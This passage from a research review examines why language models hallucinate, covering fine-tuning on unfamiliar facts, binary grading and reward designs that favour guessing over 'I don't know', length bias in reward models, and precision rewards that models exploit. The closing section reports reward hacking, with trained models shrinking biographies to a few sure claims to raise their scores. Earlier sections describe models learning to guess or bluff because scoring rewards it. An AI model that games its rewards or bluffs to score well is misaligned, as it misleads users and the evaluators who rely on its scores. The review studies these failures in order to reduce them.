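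Two studies from 2025 agree that training a model on new facts makes it less accurate on facts it already knew, but they disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a subject of study. When all the training facts about one attribute were new, the model's accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious damage if the training set had no known facts of the same type. Errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, whatever their meaning. The researchers trace the errors to weaker attention to the person's name. Ending the training with known facts repaired most of the damage. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a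 model trained on known facts alone.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the opposite about attention. They pretrained a very small model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had stored about the original people, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A toy network with no attention layers behaved much the same way, which suggests that the forgetting happens in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues' table supports this, because training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model.

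Zucchet and colleagues' model lost old facts before it had learned many new ones, so stopping training early would not have preserved the old ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly.

### Forgetting and bluffing

This forgetting is not quite what Schulman described, because his argument concerns questions that the model can't answer, while these experiments mostly measure questions that it could answer before fine-tuning. A model that had only learned to make up answers when it lacked them would still get those earlier questions right, such as which country Milan is in.

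Kaplan and colleagues consider whether the errors come from learning to answer regardless of knowledge, and argue that the results for codes count against this explanation. Both kinds of invented place, codes and name-like ones, gave the model equal practice at stating facts it had no basis for, but only the name-like ones caused much forgetting. This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't show whether the model makes up answers about places it has never encountered, because the held-out questions were all about facts it knew.

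*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* tests bluffing more directly. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. The less familiar a new question was, the more the model leaned towards B and C. The researchers' explanation is that a model that can't learn each unfamiliar answer can still reduce its training loss by learning what such answers usually look like. It then falls back on this "blind guess" whenever a question is unfamiliar.

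With trivia questions, the usual answer to an unfamiliar example is a specific name or date, so the model's blind guess is a made-up name or date. When the researchers changed the labels on the unfamiliar examples to "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

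These results show that fine-tuning examples can control whether a model makes up answers, but not that fine-tuning causes it to start doing so. Pretrained models already complete "PGGB stands for" with a made-up expansion. Zucchet and colleagues' model became overconfident about people absent from its pretraining data as soon as it began to learn facts about the people in it. Example answers that always name a date may only reinforce what the model already does. If so, removing unknown facts from the fine-tuning set would prevent forgetting without teaching the model to abstain, since none of the remaining answers would be "I don't know".

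Fine-tuning can also undo honesty that a model already has. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, made a model much less likely to admit ignorance. Training it on when to refuse restored much of its honesty in only 60 updates. Even before that training, its internal activity still differed between questions within its knowledge and questions beyond it, so the model could still recognize its ignorance but had mostly stopped expressing it. This fits Schulman's account better than the forgetting experiments do.

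### Unknown facts in real training sets

How much hallucination this mechanism explains depends on how many unknown facts developers train on. The measured shares are high, but they come from collections of factual questions. The share was 36% for PaLM 2-S. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 169,000 training questions in the same way and found that 42% were unknown to Qwen2-7B and 40% to Llama 3 8B. An assistant's fine-tuning data also includes requests to summarise, rewrite or draft something, many of which need no obscure facts. None of these studies measured the share in a commercial assistant's data.

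The closest to a realistic test is Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. This is the kind of copying Schulman warned about. Fine-tuning lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, a net loss of 2.5 points. The best accuracy in any run was 86.9%, so the potential loss was 7.4 points. With self-distillation the model finished at 85.2%, and judges preferred its answers slightly more often than those of the ordinary fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data therefore does cause forgetting, but the effect is modest and largely avoidable. The experiment did not measure bluffing.

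*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared full fine-tuning with a lighter method that keeps answers close to what the pretrained model would have written. Full fine-tuning introduced new knowledge, which often made the answers worse. Developers can avoid some of this by choosing training examples that suit the model, as Meta did for Llama 3, according to Gekhman and colleagues. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and defines it as rebuilding the training data to require fewer facts the base model lacks.

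Such filtering is harder for long answers, where one example may contain dozens of claims, and it doesn't prevent all forgetting. When Li and colleagues trained models only on facts they partly knew, about 9% of the facts that Qwen2 had known well still dropped to weakly known or unknown, compared with about 1% for Llama 3. Some of these changes are due to chance, because simply repeating the test can change a fact's category.

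### Knowing the fact and knowing the model

The contractor who writes the birthday and the rater who accepts "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" both lead training to reward made-up answers. The rater doesn't know whether the claim is true, while the contractor knows the date is right but doesn't know whether the model has ever encountered it.

Better fact-checking helps the rater but may make the contractor's problem worse. A contractor who spends an hour in an archive to find an obscure date produces the kind of example that teaches a model to answer when it lacks the knowledge. A record of the model's own attempts at the question would help. A program can collect these attempts and compare them with the right answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did. This part of hallucination would therefore remain even if everyone involved judged facts perfectly.

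Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. Fine-tuning examples can show a model how to express doubt, reject a false premise or admit a mistake, but the people writing them can't tell which questions need those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, so it can learn the limits of its knowledge. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. He adds that the model may need some fine-tuning on "I don't know" first, since reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives.

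*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* tests this idea. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so an answer with probability p of being right earned 5p − 3 points on average. When abstaining scored 0, answering scored better on average only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also lost 3 points, answering scored better on average if there was any chance of being right, and the model guessed.

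The researchers had the correct answers, so they penalized every wrong answer. In RLHF, the penalty depends on a rater noticing the error, so missed errors make guessing worthwhile at lower confidence. Schulman acknowledged that raters may lack the information to verify a claim. He also pointed out that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which show which answer is better but not by how much, so it could not teach the language model exactly when to express doubt.

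## Grading that rewards guessing over "I don't know"

Scoring can reward guessing even when the scorer recognises every wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, although his birthday is in autumn. Anyone who knew the date would have rejected all three answers. But if a test awards a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score and never lowers it.

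### Why abstaining never pays

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats abstaining on every test with binary grading. Suppose a question has n plausible answers, and let q(r) be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that the grader accepts answer r. The grader accepts at least one of the answers, so these probabilities add up to at least 1:

$$\sum_{r} q(r) \ge 1$$

At least one answer must then have a probability of 1/n or more, and giving that answer earns at least 1/n points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that has no information about someone's birthday still earns about 0.003 points on average by guessing one of the 365 dates.

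The proof assumes that the question has an acceptable answer other than "I don't know". A few tests include questions for which "I don't know" is the only acceptable answer. In one, from a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of an explosion, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb.

Credit for abstaining changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer still scores 0, and an abstention scores t. A model that is right with probability p scores p on average by answering, so answering is worthwhile only when p > t. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

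A penalty for errors has the same effect. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t leaves a correct answer with 1 point and an abstention with 0, while a wrong answer now loses L points, where

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Rescaling the scores doesn't change which choice is best, so a penalty of 3 points has the same effect as 75% credit for abstaining. Both are cases of the earlier decision rule in which the scorer catches every error.

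### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. They include GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions), SWE-bench (2,294 programming problems), and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from many academic fields). Nine of the ten give almost no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A grader following these instructions may well score a made-up answer above an honest "I don't know".

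Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and gave its confidence as 0% each time would be perfectly calibrated. Leaderboards rarely include tests designed to measure hallucination.

Binary grading can favour the less honest of two models. Kalai and colleagues showed this by running two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

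| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

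When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question. Its accuracy rose by about 6 points and its error rate by 56, so it was right on only about one in ten of the questions it had previously declined. It had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, which is hard to explain if it couldn't tell which questions those were.

### Stating the scoring in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test scores errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tried this with four leading models on the same SimpleQA questions.

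They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
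| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's false answers and about two-thirds of the other models'. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then stated in each question how much credit abstaining would earn. The credit was 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. When abstaining earned no credit, the model used the check to choose the better of its two answers instead of to abstain. The check now improved every model's score at every setting. At a penalty of 1 point, for example, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

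Stating the rule also helped on its own. At the same penalty, GPT-5 averaged only 0.05 when the question did not mention the scoring, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it did. All four models abstained more as the credit rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have earned more. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the question included an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident.

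The experiment shows that whether a remedy for hallucination looks like an improvement can depend on the scoring rule. No models were trained in the experiment, so it can't show how much of the models' overconfidence came from earlier tests. Users also seldom say how serious an error would be, so in ordinary use a model has to estimate that.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Some newer tests do penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* contains difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions no credit or penalty. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as correct ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

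The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread. It leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score in late 2026, at 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all the questions incorrectly, but its hallucination rate was about 57% because the rate counts only the 21% that it did not get right.

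Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, was close, at 8%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, as long as it declines most of the questions it can't answer.

When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above zero. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy, so the progress is considerable. Much of that progress seems to come from greater knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the June score of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives a hallucination rate of 50% for Opus 5, which tends to answer even when it is uncertain. Some of the most knowledgeable models therefore still often guess when they don't know,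 although Gemini's 4% shows that a current model can avoid most of these guesses.

Artificial Analysis's main index, a prominent overall ranking, now also counts hallucination. Version 5.0 gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and a fifth wrong, and declines the rest. Answering a few more questions would raise its total only if more than about 63% of the new answers were right, so random guessing no longer raises its score, at least on this part of the index.

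### From test scores to training rewards

A leaderboard does not train a model, which weakens the argument that benchmarks cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use test scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models. That is plausible, and companies do publish scores on many of the tests in the survey. But nobody has measured how strongly this selection affects hallucination. Developers can also release a model despite a lower score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini, which was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

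Training against an answer key removes this uncertainty because the score is the reward, and no human has to notice an error. If hallucination came mainly from errors that raters miss, this training should remove most hallucination on questions the key covers.

OpenAI's results for its reasoning models were an early sign that hallucination does not come from raters who cannot check facts. In the company's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The rate was 48% for o4-mini and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and false. The comparison can't isolate the effect of answer-key training, because OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning. o4-mini is also a small model, and small models store fewer facts.

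Li and Ng (2025) found more hallucination in six reasoning models than in their counterparts (*The Hallucination Dilemma*, also titled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*). However, only two of the six, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had themselves gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. In one of the three tests, the model judges which of two answers is true, so a "hallucination" on that test is a wrong judgement, not an invented statement.

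Li and Ng examined 200 of these judgements that R1 got wrong and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training, got right. Most of the errors came from false steps in R1's reasoning. When they rewarded reasoning steps that were supported by the evidence supplied and penalized steps that contradicted it, their models hallucinated less and did better at mathematics. This supports part of the claim about missed errors, because checking more of the answer made the models more truthful.

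They also explain how a model can get stuck on a false answer. Suppose it gives the same wrong date every time. Every attempt scores zero, so the training algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce and leaves the model unchanged. Grading against the answer key catches the error each time, but that doesn't help unless the model sometimes gives a different answer.

### Lost refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how answer-key training affects whether models say "I don't know". They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. They created some of these questions by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or blur a necessary detail in a solvable problem.

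In one original problem, someone writes the consecutive integers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. Without the words "starting from 1", the problem has no single solution. Given this version, a model with ordinary answer-key training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusal rates fell sharply for every model, by more than 80% in some cases. After training, the three larger models declined to answer between 0% and 9% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test. One of the three was a base model, so the result doesn't depend on earlier human feedback.

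Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones largely reversed the loss. The same three models then declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable questions, and their scores fell by at most eight percentage points on any of five ordinary mathematics tests. This barely helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still declined only 1% to 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

This remedy teaches a model to recognise questions that nobody can answer, which is different from recognising facts it doesn't know. On solvable problems, "I don't know" still earned no more reward than a wrong answer. The skill carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all the answerable test questions were in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

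The labels weren't perfect either. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the problems that o3-mini had rewritten, and about 13% failed their check. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded models for declining problems that had solutions.

### The same training with a different reward

The clearest test keeps the answer key the same and changes only the score for abstaining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models this way. With the binary reward, a correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" lost 1. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" scored 0 instead. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions that the models answered from memory. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

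| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

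The binary reward made both models more accurate but also more likely to hallucinate, because they stopped abstaining. The three-way reward reduced Qwen's false answers by about four-fifths and Llama's by about three-fifths, compared with no further training. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy by four percentage points and Llama's by one. When Qwen answered after training with the three-way reward, it was right about 59% of the time, compared with 29% after binary training.

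The training algorithm explains why abstention disappears. It samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose three of four answers are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all four score −1, so nothing changes. If one of the wrong answers had been right, the average would rise to −0.5, and training would make "I don't know" less likely, along with the remaining wrong answers. Abstaining can never score above the average, so each lucky guess makes it rarer. Under the three-way reward, an abstention among three wrong answers scores 0 against an average of −0.75, so it becomes more likely.

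These results are strong evidence against the idea that hallucination requires raters to miss errors. The scorer had the right answers throughout, yet hallucination rose under one reward and fell under the other. False reasoning steps that the answer key never checked can't explain the difference either, because the test counted false final answers.

But most of the hallucination was there before the binary reward. The models were already giving false answers to more than half of the questions, and the binary reward added about ten percentage points. Both models had been through earlier instruction training, so raters' mistakes may have contributed to the starting level.

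Binary rewards do not always increase false answers either. When the models could consult retrieved documents, binary training lowered Llama's rate of false answers from 54.1% to 47.7%. The rate fell because the model learned to find many more correct answers, even though it almost completely stopped abstaining.

### When rewarding abstention fails

Other experiments have found it harder to teach models when to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe earlier runs that compared a binary reward with one that penalised errors. When the scoring also penalised errors, training with the penalty led to better scores for all three models on both sets of questions. In five of the six cases, though, the model trained with the penalty still scored below the zero it would have earned by declining every question.

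In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B with several versions of the penalty. The differences between versions varied so much from run to run that none was a reliable improvement. Part of the problem is that the algorithm compares the model's answers to a question only with one another. Under their scoring, if the model attempts the question in every sample, a heavier penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change the comparison. As Goldberg pointed out, training can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it.

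The opposite failure is also possible. If every sampled answer is an abstention, all the scores are equal and nothing pushes the model to try answering again. A scoring rule with the right incentives can therefore still fail to produce a model that follows them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to the proposal to penalise errors.

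One way around this is to set the reward separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information. It first estimates the probability p that the model will answer a given question correctly. The reward for declining is then about 1 − p, adjusted if the model declines too often or too rarely. The reward for an attempt averages p, so answering has the higher expected reward when the model is right more than half the time. The estimate relies on a record of the model's own attempts, which people writing example answers don't have.

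Terven and colleagues had more success leaving the answering model alone and training a separate component to decide which answers to show. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, their component showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, the component did better than the filter on average but still worse than declining every question, so a component tuned on one kind of question may not be reliable on another.

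### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also state how sure it is, leaving the decision about whether to use its answer until later. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried stating the required confidence in each training question and penalising errors accordingly, much as in an open rubric. But the model declined to answer about as often whatever threshold the question stated, and too often even when errors carried no penalty.

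They then had the model give a confidence p with each answer. If v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

The first term rewards being right, and the second penalises the difference between the stated confidence p and the result. If the true probability of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 points on average if it states 30%, and loses 0.27 if it states 90%. When p = q, the average reward is q², so the model still gains by becoming more accurate.

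Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics with this reward. On 100 very hard competition problems, its calibration error was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.56 after ordinary answer-key training. The better calibration did not reduce accuracy, which was slightly higher at 39.5%, compared with 36.1%.

Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, although the training had included no factual questions. The model's accuracy stayed at about 6%, but its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but far worse than GPT-5's 0.10. If the model had declined to answer whenever its stated confidence was below 50%, it would still have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly, down from about 80% or more before the training. Learning to estimate confidence in mathematics helped with factual questions, but the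 model was still overconfident about many facts it didn't know.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success with thresholds. Its method lets developers set how confident a model must be before it answers. The method needs no separate component to decide whether to answer, and it largely preserves the model's other abilities.

### Questions without an answer key

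Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key. The experiments with answer keys show that scoring can cause or prevent hallucination on short questions, but they can't show what share of the false statements in longer answers comes from scoring.

Grading with an answer key also produces errors on short questions. Terven and colleagues' program accepted only answers that matched a listed wording. They later reviewed 150 responses and judged that 40 of the 62 the program had marked wrong were correct. They did not choose the sample to represent the whole test, so the overall error rate is probably different. But a scorer that rejects correct answers trains a model to withhold some of them, as an overcautious rater does.

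Developers still depend on raters, or on models that imitate their judgements, to score open-ended answers, and these scorers can also penalise "I don't know". Hosking's crowdworkers lowered their ratings more for refusals than for factual errors, and the WildBench instructions have a similar effect. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues note that the guidelines don't quantify these differences. Without those amounts, neither a rater nor a model can determine whether an answer with a 60% chance of being right is better than no answer.

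## Rewarding detail in long answers

A long answer, such as a biography or a history of coffee, can contain dozens of claims, and a rater usually gives one verdict on the whole answer. Even honest, careful raters can reward false claims if they want a full answer, because every claim a model adds is another chance to be wrong.

Suppose a model makes ten claims about a person, each with a 95% chance of being true. On average, 9.5 are true and 0.5 are false. The model then adds ten claims it is less sure of, each with a 60% chance of being true. The answer now has, on average, 15.5 true claims and 4.5 false ones. It contains more information and looks more complete, but 77.5% of its claims are true, down from 95%.

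### Which scoring rules favour the longer answer

That share is the answer's precision. If S of its T claims are true, precision is S/T. Recall measures how much of what the answer should contain is actually there. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in a biography, so the researchers who built SAFE used a fixed number K, the number of true claims a reader is assumed to want. They combined the two measures into a score called F1@K:

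$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

This average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so an answer needs high precision and high recall to score well. The table applies several rules to the example.

| Scoring rule | Ten claims | Twenty claims |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 77.5% |
| Number of true claims | 9.5 | 15.5 |
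| F1@10 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| F1@20 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| True claims minus false claims | 9 | 11 |
| True claims minus three times the false claims | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that every claim is true | 60% | 0.4% |

The longer answer scores higher under F1@K when K is at least 12. It also scores higher if the penalty for a false claim is less than 1.5 times the reward for a true one. The last row assumes that errors are independent. A rule that gives credit only for flawless answers strongly favours short ones.

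None of these rules is always correct, because the right K depends on what the reader wants. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in a collection of model answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that using a different collection could change the F1@K of the same answers by more than 0.1.

### Running out of reliable facts

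The example assumes that the added claims are less reliable than the first ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were true at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the length, about 90% of those added beyond the first 100 words were true, so accuracy fell much less than in the example.

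They considered three explanations. Early mistakes might cause later ones, but when they put a false detail in the first sentence, such as a wrong birthday for Harrison Ford, the rest of the biography was as accurate as before. A long preceding text might reduce accuracy, but a 200-word section on someone's career was about 92.5% accurate however much text came before it. The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. Two 400-word texts, one on a person's early life and one on their career, were 86.0% accurate, compared with 88.3% when each text covered both topics.

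How much accuracy a model loses by adding detail therefore depends on how much it knows about the subject. According to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 models was down to around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On their own harder questions about law, medicine, research and programming, the best model they tested was wrong about 30% of the time even with web search. (Their count includes claims that the cited source does not support.)

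### What FLAME found at each training stage

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how training affects this trade-off. It followed Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, through fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and then DPO. At each stage the model wrote biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia. The score is the average percentage of correct claims per biography.

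| Training | Score | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with five example biographies in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME's version of both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the score, but both stages added more wrong facts than correct ones. Fine-tuning added 5.8 correct facts and 13.3 wrong ones per biography, and DPO added 3.5 correct and 8.2 wrong, so only about 30% of the net additions were correct at each stage. DPO also made the biographies 22% longer and answers to everyday requests 64% longer. On those requests, a GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 73% of the time.

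In the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model, rather than human raters, scored its own answers for how well they followed instructions. The experiment therefore shows what a reward for helpfulness can do, whether a person or a model gives it. The results were worst for biographies. On the factual questions among the everyday requests, DPO added 6.2 correct facts and 5.6 wrong ones per answer. On a third set of questions, it added 6.9 correct facts and only 1.0 wrong one.

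A smaller experiment in the same paper counts against the idea that better checking would remove hallucination. Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents to consult, which raised its biography score from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote from memory. A careful fact-checker would usually have made the same choices, but the trained model scored only 23.5 without the documents. Training on pairs written entirely from memory, with the more accurate biography preferred, gave a score of 41.6. Correct preferences can therefore increase hallucination if the preferred answers contain facts the model doesn't have, much as a contractor's well-researched example can in fine-tuning.

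FLAME therefore trains the model to imitate its own pretrained answers instead of human ones when a request calls for facts, and it adds pairs ranked by precision to DPO. Lin and colleagues reported that this improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness, as a judge preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method, accuracy again improved, but the helpfulness result did not hold up, with the new model winning only 37.7% of comparisons. They had to use a different judge and different reward models, which may explain part of the gap.

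### Length as a driver of reward

FLAME shows that answers grew longer, but not how much of the reward came from length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this in small models with three sets of preference data, including the human comparisons from the WebGPT project. The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Yet the scores from a reward model trained on their choices correlated strongly with length, at 0.72 on average across several answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning then increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

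To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On the WebGPT data, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. More of the gain remained on machine-labelled conversations (27%) and on technical questions labelled by readers' upvotes (53%).

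Another experiment used a reward that depended only on length, rising up to a target length and falling beyond it. On WebGPT questions, language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the fine-tuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were not just choosing the longer answer, because the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model won only 48% of the time.

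The reward model had apparently learned little except length. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. The raters' slight tendency to choose longer answers had become a strong pressure on the model to write them, even though each rater may have had a good reason for the choice.

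Singhal and colleagues did not check facts, and an answer can grow longer without making more claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did check them in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, where they trained Qwen3-8B with a language model's ratings of overall quality as the reward. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, because the rating depended more on thorough coverage.

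### Gaming a reward for accuracy

Developers can reward accuracy directly by having an automatic checker score each answer, but a score based on precision, the share of claims that are correct, is easy to exploit. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) points out that a model can score very highly by making only the claim it is surest of.

Several models have moved in that direction. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested an existing method that fine-tunes a model to be more factual. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average biography score from 0.487 to 0.541, but correct facts fell from 17.6 per biography to 5.7. Wrong facts fell by almost the same proportion, so about 59% of the facts were correct both before and after.

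The most extreme case is FAITH, a 2026 method that rewards short correct answers and appropriate refusals. When Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained this way for biographies, its answers were about one sentence long and averaged 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared, at 37%, and by far the lowest F1@20.

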